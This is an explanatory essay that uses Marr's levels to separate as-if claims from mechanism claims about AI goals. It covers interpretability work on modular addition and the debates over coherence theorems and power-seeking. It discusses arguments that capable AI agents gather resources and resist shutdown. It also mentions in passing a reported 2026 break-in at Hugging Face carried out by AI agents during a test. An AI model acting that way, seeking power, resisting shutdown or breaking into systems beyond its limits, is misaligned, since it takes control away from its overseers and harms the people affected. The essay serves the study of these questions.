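# Marr's levels of analysis and claims about what AI systems want and how they reason

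## Marr's three levels and the claims they separate

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of question about any system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a neural network. The computational level concerns which function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to compute it. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the levels in his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982.

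The scheme became standard in cognitive science, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. It is useful there because people describe AI systems in words that fit more than one level. For example, "It is trying to reach the exit" may mean that a system's moves lead to the exit, or that something inside the system represents the exit and computes how to get there. Evidence for the first claim may not show whether the second is true.

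### The cash register

Marr developed the levels after becoming disappointed with how little recordings from nerve cells explained. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists had learned to record from single cells. They found, for instance, cells in the frog's retina that fire at small dark moving discs and look very much like bug detectors. Marr shared the enthusiasm for this work, and in 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in motor skills. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) admitted that even if that theory was correct, it did not show how to program a mechanical arm. Recordings from cells described behaviour without explaining it, and physiology lacked an account of the problem that the cells solve.

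Marr's example of such an account is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the "what" is addition, which maps (3, 4) to 7 and every other pair of numbers to its sum. The "why", which people tend to forget, is that adding prices, rather than multiplying them, matches what everyone expects of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr states that these conditions define addition, which makes it the right function for the job.

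Marr's four conditions don't single out ordinary addition, because a two-digit register that rolls over from 99 to 0 also satisfies them. A further condition would rule out the rollover, for example that replacing an item with a more expensive one must always raise the bill. Marr's point still holds despite this slip, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often use rollover addition as a task.

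The computational level covers why a computation is appropriate as well as which outputs go with which inputs. A faulty cash register that returns 8 for 3 and 4 also has a table of inputs and outputs, and we can call it faulty only if we know why it should add. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) criticises the way language researchers use a word's statistical unexpectedness as a theory. It likewise requires a computational-level theory to give the goal of the computation, the reason that goal is appropriate and the logic of the strategy.

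In Marr's usage, the goal of a computation is what the computation is for, so a cash register can have a goal without wanting the bill to come out right. Marr's discussion of the housefly gives another example. Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio had worked out how vision controls the fly's flight, and one part of the control system steers the fly after small moving objects. This part uses two visual terms. One depends on the angle at which the target appears and keeps the target centred, and the other depends on how fast that angle changes. The fly can intercept another fly a few inches away but not an elephant a hundred yards away, because the system's built-in parameters suit a nearby fly. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of the visual world around it. Interception is the goal of the computation in the sense that it explains the values of the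 parameters, but it does not follow that the fly contains a description of its target or a plan for catching it.

The algorithmic level covers the choice of how to write numbers and of a procedure that works on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, a register can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. Other procedures would give the same totals and might be faster or more tolerant of errors in the data.

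The implementational level covers the wires and transistors of an electronic register, or the moving parts of a mechanical one. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, implemented in a very different material. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm, which cannot lose.

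Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled, since an answer at one level leaves a wide choice at the others. He therefore urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from findings about nerve cells, especially before one knows what the cells have to compute. He also concluded that behaviour can tell algorithms apart if one looks at the failures, because different algorithms for the same function tend to break down in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Marr and Poggio proposed an algorithm in 1976 for matching the images of the two eyes, but perceptual experiments convinced them that the brain does not use it. Their 1979 replacement kept the same computational theory and fitted the experimental evidence better.

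### Where the parts of a trained network go

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable weights and passes on a result, called its activation. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights to improve a score, called the training objective. Nobody writes down the procedure that results, which is why researchers have to ask what it is.

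*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to these systems and places the training objective at the computational level. For a language model, that objective is mostly next-token prediction, which means guessing the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. The objective can explain odd behaviour. The paper cites tests by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This difference makes no sense as counting, but it is roughly what one should expect from a system trained to produce likely text.

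The training objective does not determine what function the finished network computes. It only specifies what training rewarded on the training examples. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that models keep showing capabilities that nobody predicted from the objective, the training data and the architecture, even though it is natural to think that we know what problem a model solves because we specified its objective.

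Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the lower two levels. Ku and colleagues put units, circuits (small groups of units that do a recognisable job together) and experiments on activations at the implementational level, by analogy with neuroscience. They study the algorithmic level with behavioural methods from psychology, such as the analysis of systematic errors. Keller and Eisenmann draw the line lower. They treat the computer hardware as the substrate, and the series of matrix multiplications in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as the algorithm that turns input text into output text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) also places a network's internal processes and representations at the algorithmic level, although Thomas Griffiths is an author of the Ku paper as well.

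Both placements have some merit. Weights resemble nerve connections in that we can measure them without knowing what they do. But they are clearly distinct from chips, since the same weights run on many kinds of chip. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has room for both placements because it lists four levels, with the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm on a separate level from the hardware that realises them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) extends Marr's three levels to five to sort theories of consciousness. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels.

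When people ask what algorithm a transformer uses, they usually don't mean its matrix multiplications. Every transformer of a given design performs the same sequence of them, whether it has learned to translate French or to play chess, so listing them doesn't explain how a particular model does its task.

A simple convention keeps the dispute from causing confusion. Weights, activations and measurements of them count as implementational data, on the same level as the chips that run the network. A statement about the procedure that the weights carry out counts as an algorithmic claim, which the data may support well or badly. This matches how interpretability researchers describe their work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating the inner computations of trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic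 Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes methods that look for algorithmic explanations by analysing activations.

### Four programs in a corridor

A toy example shows how much room there is between behaviour and procedure. Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A program moves a token that starts somewhere in cells 1 to 4. At every turn the program receives a map with the token and the exit marked on it, and it outputs "left" or "right". The mapping from what a program observes to what it does is its *policy*. Throughout training the exit is in cell 5. Four programs get a perfect score:

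- A lookup table has one entry for each of cells 1 to 4, and every entry is "right".
- A fixed rule outputs "right" whatever the map shows.
- An exit-seeking planner generates routes on the map, finds the shortest one that ends at the exit and takes its first step.
- An edge-seeking planner does the same with the rightmost cell as its target.

The four policies are identical on the training maps, so watching the programs on those maps cannot tell them apart. If the exit is in cell 1 and the token is in cell 3, the exit-seeking planner turns left and the other three go right. A change like this between training situations and later ones is called a *distribution shift*.

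This shift separates the exit-seeking planner from the rest but leaves three programs that we can't yet tell apart. Further shifts can distinguish them. We could lengthen the corridor to seven cells, since the table has no entry for the new cells. We could also build a wall between cells 3 and 4 and add a side passage from cell 2 to cell 4, so that getting from cell 3 to cell 4 requires first stepping back to cell 2.

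| Program | Training: exit in 5, token in 3 | Exit in 1, token in 3 | Seven cells, exit in 7, token in 6 | Wall after cell 3, exit in 5, token in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | right | right | no entry | right, into the wall |
| Fixed rule | right | right | right | right, into the wall |
| Exit-seeking planner | right | left | right | left |
| Edge-seeking planner | right | right | right | left |

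Together the three shifts distinguish all four programs, but this depends on starting with a list of four candidates. A fifth program could compare the exit's cell number with the token's and step towards the exit. It plans nothing, yet it also turns left when the exit moves to cell 1. The left turn therefore shows that the exit's position affects the choice, but not that the program compared routes. The wall would distinguish this fifth program from one that plans, but somebody could then add a special case for walls. For any finite set of tests, there is a lookup table that passes them all.

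The example also shows that programs can be alike on one of Marr's levels and differ on another. The two planners apply the same procedure to different targets, so they compute different functions outside the training maps. The table and the fixed rule use different procedures but compute the same function on any five-cell corridor. A shifted test directly provides evidence about the function, over a wider range of inputs than training covered. It provides evidence about the procedure only if we make some assumption about which procedures are available.

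### As-if claims, mechanism claims and linking premises

An *as-if claim* is a claim that a system behaves as a maximizer, planner or reasoner would. After the exit moves to cell 1, "it behaves as if it seeks the right-hand edge" is true of the lookup table, the fixed rule and the edge-seeking planner. A *mechanism claim* is a claim that a particular procedure runs inside the system. "It searches for routes to the right-hand edge" is true only of the edge-seeking planner.

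As-if claims can be exact enough to prove. Decision theorists, for example, have shown that choices of a certain kind match those of someone who maximizes a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). An as-if claim can also be all one needs. Someone who only wants to know where the token goes next in the five-cell corridor doesn't need to know whether a table or a rule produces the move. The difference starts to matter when the corridor changes, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what systems will do in situations that their training did not include. A mechanism claim can help there, because a procedure determines what a system does in cases that nobody has tried. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, make such a claim when they call a trained network a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it runs a search guided by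 a target of its own.

A *linking premise* is the extra assumption needed to infer a claim at one level from a claim at another. "It turned left when the exit moved, therefore it plans" depends on the premise that no simpler procedure would have turned left, which the fifth program shows is false. "Training rewarded reaching the exit, therefore the system seeks exits" depends on the premise that training installs the criterion it rewards, and three of the four programs in the corridor are counterexamples to that.

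Premises of this kind are also needed in the opposite direction. An engineer who finds a route planner inside a network can predict the token's next move only by assuming that the planner's output controls the token and knowing which target the planner uses. Reassuring arguments can lack necessary premises as easily as alarming ones. "It is only matrix multiplication" is true of every transformer, including any that plans, so it cannot show that a given transformer does not plan. Keller and Eisenmann object to reductionist arguments of roughly this sort in the debate over whether AI cognition is possible.

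*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) addresses the same problem for psychologists who use large AI models as stand-ins for human subjects. A model may match people at the computational level by solving the same task and still differ from them at the algorithmic level. The paper recommends that researchers test "linking hypotheses" between a model's internals and human measures by intervening on the model.

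Researchers do much of this testing with two tools. One is a *probe*, a simple model trained to read some quantity off a network's activations. Suppose that a network has learned the corridor task, and that a probe can recover the exit's cell number from the activations in its middle layer. The network may still not use that information. The exit appears on the input map, so even a network that always outputs "right" might encode the exit's position without using it. Ku and colleagues make the general point that finding such a pattern cannot by itself establish that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour.

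*Activation patching* addresses this weakness. The experimenter runs the network on a map with the exit in cell 1, saves the middle-layer activations, then runs it again with the exit in cell 5, replacing the middle-layer activations with the saved ones. If the output flips from "right" to "left", something in those activations that varies with the exit's position influences the move. This is considerably stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it doesn't show that the network compares routes, because the output of the fifth program, which simply steps towards the exit, would flip too. Showing that the network searches would require evidence that it represents candidate routes and compares them.

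### Networks that add on a circle

The corridor is invented, but researchers have studied a real case of the same kind in detail and still argue about it. The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n, as the register does when it rolls over. On a clock face n is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned this task, in a paper of 2023 that later authors treat as the starting point. The networks had placed the numbers on circles. A number a becomes the point

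(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)),

where f is a frequency, which fixes how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Each network used a handful of frequencies at once. On Nanda's reading the network then adds the two angles, to get

(cos(2πf(a+b)/n), sin(2πf(a+b)/n)),

and the position of this point gives the answer. On the clock face, with f = 1, the number 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 sits at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the place of the number 2. Adding angles in this way requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Nanda's group credited the multiplication to the transformer's attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different positions in the input. They supported the account with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a network and check what breaks.

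Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), named this procedure the Clock and reported that very similar networks often use another one, which they called the Pizza. The Pizza adds the two points as vectors, with no multiplication at that stage. For 8 and 6, the resulting vector points at 210 degrees, half of 420, so the later layers can still recover the answer. But its length depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the clock face. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their vectors cancel, and the network would need other frequencies to find the answer. When Zhong's group varied the networks' width and attention strength, they saw sharp transitions between the Clock and the Pizza. They often found several imperfect copies of the Pizza running in parallel within one network.

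In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, rather than two separate procedures for the same function as in the corridor example. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Many numbers fit each remainder, but only one fits both. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons of one frequency fire for a particular group of candidate answers, which lie close together when you step around the circle with a stride set by that frequency. The correct answer is where the groups for a few different frequencies overlap. The number of frequencies a network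 needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

Their evidence covers transformers and plain layered networks (multilayer perceptrons) of one to four layers. In the plain networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted sums of sine waves and keep perfect test accuracy. The deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b itself after the first layer. They explain how Clock and Pizza can be one algorithm by comparing them to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections by visiting all the neighbours of a point before going further out. Programmers can write it with different data structures and get very different machine code, but they still call it breadth-first search.

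One can accept that claim about description and still hold that Clock and Pizza differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed the difference itself. They downloaded two trained models that Zhong's group had published, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and examined how the first-layer activations for a given frequency are arranged when n is 59. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation and the points formed a flat disc, as expected for a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise under ordinary training. If they are right, part of the original finding was factually wrong. However, their theorem rests on a simplified model of the neurons, which they checked over many training runs, and it concerns the first layer after attention.

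They also found a remaining difference between the networks. A plain network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of combining them first as the others do, arranges its activations on a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions. McCracken's abstract algorithm covers this network too, so whether it runs the same algorithm as the disc-shaped ones depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm has to be. The procedures are the same if "narrow the answer down with several overlapping groups" is enough, but they differ if the description includes the shape of the intermediate results. If it includes every weight, even two training runs of the same design will hardly ever match.

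Marr's levels do not determine how much detail a description should have. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level. This placement is odd by Marr's definition, because the algorithm specifies steps, and a network could compute the same sums by different steps. It fits better as a coarse description at the algorithmic level, with Clock, Pizza and torus as finer descriptions beneath it.

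Claims about the mechanisms behind goals and planning have the same problem. If a network scores a few possible moves and picks the best, one researcher may call this search while another reserves the word for a procedure that looks several moves ahead, even if they agree about every activation. To test whether a network "runs a search", researchers first have to specify which intermediate results the search must produce and how coarse a match will count.

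## Coherence and power-seeking theorems

One long-running argument about advanced AI reaches a conclusion about a system's goals without evidence from inside any system. Its first premise is that a highly capable agent will avoid any strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. The second is that an agent that avoids all such strategies must be an *expected utility maximizer*, meaning that it always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one utility function. The third is that expected utility maximizers are dangerous, because almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The conclusion is that highly capable AI will be dangerous.

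Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, popularised it. Yudkowsky summarises the middle step as "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", where coherent choices are choices that fit some utility function. The word "appear" limits this to a claim that such agents behave as if they had a utility function. The last step, about danger, seems to also require an agent that steers towards some result and overcomes what stands in its way. Since 2018, people have disputed whether the mathematics can get us from the claim about behaviour to the claim about danger.

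### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The central theorem dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved it as part of their theory of games. It concerns preferences among lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

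- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

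An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to every outcome in such a way that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery over outcomes x₁ to xₙ is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. We can set u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0. To find u(banana), we offer the agent a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble that yields either an apple or a cherry, and vary the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of an apple is 60%, u(banana) is 0.6. The theorem guarantees that these three numbers also fit the agent's choices among all other lotteries over the three fruits. For example, it will choose a banana over a coin toss between an apple and a cherry, whose expected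 utility is 0.5.

We inferred the 0.6 from the agent's choices, and it need not exist anywhere inside the agent. One program might store the three utilities and compute weighted averages. Another might follow the rule "take the gamble if the chance of an apple is above 60%, otherwise take the banana". Both make the same choice whenever we offer a banana or such a gamble, although the second never multiplies a utility by a probability. The theorem gives us a function that describes the agent's choices. This function is the "what" of Marr's computational level, and it doesn't specify the steps the agent uses to choose.

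Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the theorem as a way to write choices down compactly. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, but if the preferences are transitive, a single ranking can replace the list of pairs. Adding lotteries makes the list infinite, but under the axioms a hundred numbers, one for each outcome, are still enough. The philosopher James Dreier made a related point in *Rational Preference* (1996). He argued that "maximize your expected utility" is useless advice, because people who obey the axioms already do so and people who break them have no utility function to maximize.

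### The money pump

The usual argument connecting the axioms to competence is the *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent whose preferences break an axiom loses money.

An agent might prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the fruit it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can offer it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost three dollars. No utility function over the fruits can describe these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple).

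The money pump requires more than circular preferences. The agent must also value money, keep trading without noticing where the trades lead, and see nothing worth having in the round trip itself. Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but hasn't been exploited, because they wanted to see Paris for a while. We can't tell from the trades alone whether the agent with the apple is being exploited or getting something it wants.

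### A utility function for any behaviour

In late 2018 Shah turned this freedom into a general objection. Take any policy at all. Call the full record of what an agent observes and does its history, and define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum utility of 1 in every possible outcome. It therefore maximizes expected utility, whatever the policy is.

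Shah's own version awards one point for every step at which the action matches the policy. A commenter pointed out that an agent can score higher by deviating from the policy. If the policy is to walk off a cliff at the third step, following it earns 3 points, but an agent that deviates at that step, survives and follows the policy for the next 97 steps earns 99. Scoring whole histories fixes this, and so does withholding all points after the first mismatch.

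All four programs from the corridor maximize a function of this kind, and so does the agent that keeps buying back its own apple. The fixed rule's function gives 1 to histories that contain only moves to the right. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Nobody can exploit them, because they never lose anything they value under the utility functions that fit their behaviour. But few people would call them goal-directed, if that means bringing about some result from many starting points.

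The claim that an AI system will look like an expected utility maximizer therefore rules out no behaviour, and we can't infer from it alone that the system is dangerous. Shah tests this by considering a deterministic world that an AI system predicts perfectly. Lotteries play no role there, so the theorem requires little more than transitivity, meaning that if the system chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. A hostile superintelligence would presumably still be dangerous in that world, but nobody would infer a takeover from transitivity.

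The theorem again places some constraint on behavior if utilities must attach to *states*, meaning snapshots of the world at one time. The circular trader's choices then can't be justified, because it ends up in the state it started from minus three cents. But the axioms don't require utilities to attach to states. That is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and most of the constraint comes from it. Shah also grants that an agent maximizing an explicitly represented utility function will usually behave in a goal-directed way, since a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple. But this argument starts from a claim about the agent's internal mechanism, which no theorem about choices establishes.

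One reply to Shah is that real systems have to use compact policies, and perhaps these are more likely to have goals. An agent that receives one of ten observations at each of a hundred steps faces 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no machine can store an arbitrary action for each. The reply may well be right about what is likely, but compactness doesn't guarantee goals, because the twitching robot and the fixed rule are about as compact as policies can be.

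### Whether coherence exerts a force

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, accepts Shah's construction but thinks it proves less than people suppose. Her first objection is that Shah argues about what is logically possible, while we want to know what is likely. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more probable than others.

Her second complaint is that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Coherence, on her view, is a relation between behaviour and the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. She imagines an assistant program shopping for a gym membership. It offers to buy a basic membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 instead for an upgrade that adds morning classes, and finally takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6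 for something worse than the $5 deal. If the program contains separate preferences for memberships, for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is so even though an observer could say that the program liked that exact sequence of purchases.

Pressure to change could also come from the program's makers, or from competition with less wasteful programs. Grace guesses that such changes would usually leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. If it wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of red and blue balls, as Shah's construction would allow. Grace expects more coherence to mean more goal-directedness, on average, because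 an agent that no longer works against itself moves the world further in some direction.

She claims only that there is a force of unknown strength. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the independence axiom in well-known experiments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also notes that the arguments cover only creatures whose choices might thwart their preferences, so a system without such preferences would presumably not be subject to this force.

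In the comments, Grace and Shah agreed on a good deal. They separated two steps, one from being intelligent to weakly having goals and the other from weakly to strongly having them. Shah accepted that coherence might drive the second step and said he had been targeting the first. He thought it questionable, for example, whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cares about anything.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly correct, although he later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used there. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay, he distinguished "behavioural EU-maximisation", in which the utility function is inferred from an agent's behaviour, from a kind that depends on internal features. The behavioural kind applies to every agent, as Shah had shown, and Ngo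 thought that nobody had adequately explained what the internal kind is. Grace suggests in a footnote that an internal preference is a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this brings back the behavioural definition.

Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, for instance that it is always better to have more. People also die when they take too much damage, so the concept is clearly related to something real. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a person contains a quantity of health points, or that we understand what such a quantity would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that proving good triage requires a scoring system like health points would be a great advance in medicine, even if the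 proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that doctors could use such scores to set priorities, but he doubted that anyone could design an artificial liver by trying to maximize health points, because the concept has no clear meaning for cells, tissues and metabolic pathways.

Doctors can set priorities using an as-if description, but designing a liver requires a description at Marr's lower levels. Ngo's objection holds against anyone who treats expected utility theory as a description of what happens inside an agent.

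This objection is weaker against Grace's example of two parked cars. In one car, a couple sits contentedly. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, so neither lets the car leave. The cars behave identically for now, but the difference between their passengers affects what the cars will do later. We can recognise passengers in a car, but there is no agreed method for finding their counterparts in a neural network.

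### Preferences with gaps

In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, disputed an earlier step of the argument. People often cite "coherence theorems" according to which any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links axioms to a utility function and isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and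 transitive preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that money pumps fail to establish completeness, the first of the four axioms. A commenter called the title plainly wrong because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, but that dispute is mostly about wording and matters less than the claim about completeness.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness forbids it. In a money pump against such an agent, the agent trades the egg and a dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either trade, but it has lost a dollar.

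The agent can avoid the second swap, however, by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album, which is acceptable to it because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

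Critics objected to the second proviso because real agents rarely know what offers they will get. One described the policy as coherence with extra steps and expected training to favour the simpler arrangement of having consistent preferences from the start. This is a reasonable guess, but money-pump arguments can't confirm it because they don't establish which agents training produces.

Shah's claim that every agent maximizes expected utility is compatible with Thornley's claim that some capable agents don't, because they are describing different sets of options. Thornley's agent has no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars, but it does have one over histories, because Shah's construction applies to any policy, including the agent's policy of remembering what it turned down. The argument for danger needs a utility function over things like eggs and dollars, which Thornley's agent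 lacks.

### The exchange of 2026

The debate resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's post, where one commenter objected that Shah had missed how the original argument works. The commenter said its practical half concerns training. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, usually bases reward on later outcomes, so strategies that run in circles earn less. A preference for histories full of circular trades may be logically possible, but training would eliminate it. As evidence, the commenter cited the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to manage it.

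The reply divided the argument into two parts. The first has to show that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. The respondent accepted training on outcomes as a good enough reason to believe the first part, and even expected future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the first part still needs to be stated and defended separately, because no theorem rules out exceptions, and an exception might be useful to people trying to build safe systems.

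The respondent has the stronger logical argument, though the two sides make nearly the same predictions. Training on outcomes is a plausible linking premise, but it is weaker than it looks because training eliminates only policies that waste effort in the situations it includes. The fixed rule in the corridor wasted no effort in training and got a perfect score, yet it leads away from the exit once the exit moves. Experiments are needed to determine how reward actually shapes a policy.

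### Counting reward functions

A second family of theorems concerns which goals an agent is likely to have reason to pursue when we don't assume what it wants. In an early example, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly higher utility, and concluded that an optimal agent would take them. The result doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because it has no use for resources.

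Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They asked what is optimal for most reward functions, where a reward function assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one room, and the right branch leads to a junction with doors to three rooms. The agent can stay forever in whichever room it enters. We draw the reward for each room independently from the same continuous distribution. If the agent is patient enough, its best choice is to go to the room with the highest reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be that room, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With ninety-nine rooms on the right, the probability would be 99/100.

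Whether one branch is more likely to be optimal depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If it counts only the reward of the next place it enters, and the junction's reward is drawn from the same distribution as the others, the two branches are equally likely to be optimal.

The theorems don't depend on random draws, which are a convenient way to treat all rooms alike. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. For any four different rewards, three quarters of the rearrangements favour the right-hand branch. Turner's group used the word "power" for roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three rooms has an average reward of 3/4 and a single room has an average of 1/2,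 so the junction has more power than the room on the left.

Like the representation theorem, this is a result about functions. An optimal policy can be a table with the entries "right" and "second door", which represents no reward and has no concept of power. Saying that it "seeks power" means only that it moves to where more rooms are within reach. The twitching robot isn't a counterexample, because some reward functions do make twitching optimal. The theorems imply only that such reward functions are rare among the rearrangements. Applying them to a particular system requires the further premise that its reward function is typical, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. If they put the only reward in the left-hand room, going left is optimal.

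The power-seeking theorems rely on the same assumption that the 2026 commenters argued over, that an agent cares about what happens in the world and not about the exact sequence of its own actions. Suppose the left-hand room also has three buttons that do nothing, and the agent must press one. There is still one final state on the left and three on the right, so the probability for the right-hand branch remains 3/4 if rewards attach to states. If we instead draw a reward for each complete history, there are three histories on each side, because each button on the left creates its own. The probability then falls to 1/2, and the tendency to keep options open disappears.

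### From optimal policies to trained ones

The 2021 paper warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real tasks are often only partly observable. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to drop the assumption of optimality. Roughly, a decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing its parameters can redirect its choices and more parameter settings lead it to choose from a larger set of options than from a smaller one.

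Suppose a developer chooses one of the four rooms as the target and trains an agent to go there, but the training is unreliable. When the target is on the right, only 80% of the resulting agents take the right-hand branch, and the rest go left. When the target is on the left, they all go left. Not all of these agents are optimal, but for three of the four targets the agent will still probably go right. If training produced agents that went left regardless of the target, the procedure would not be retargetable and the theorem would not apply.

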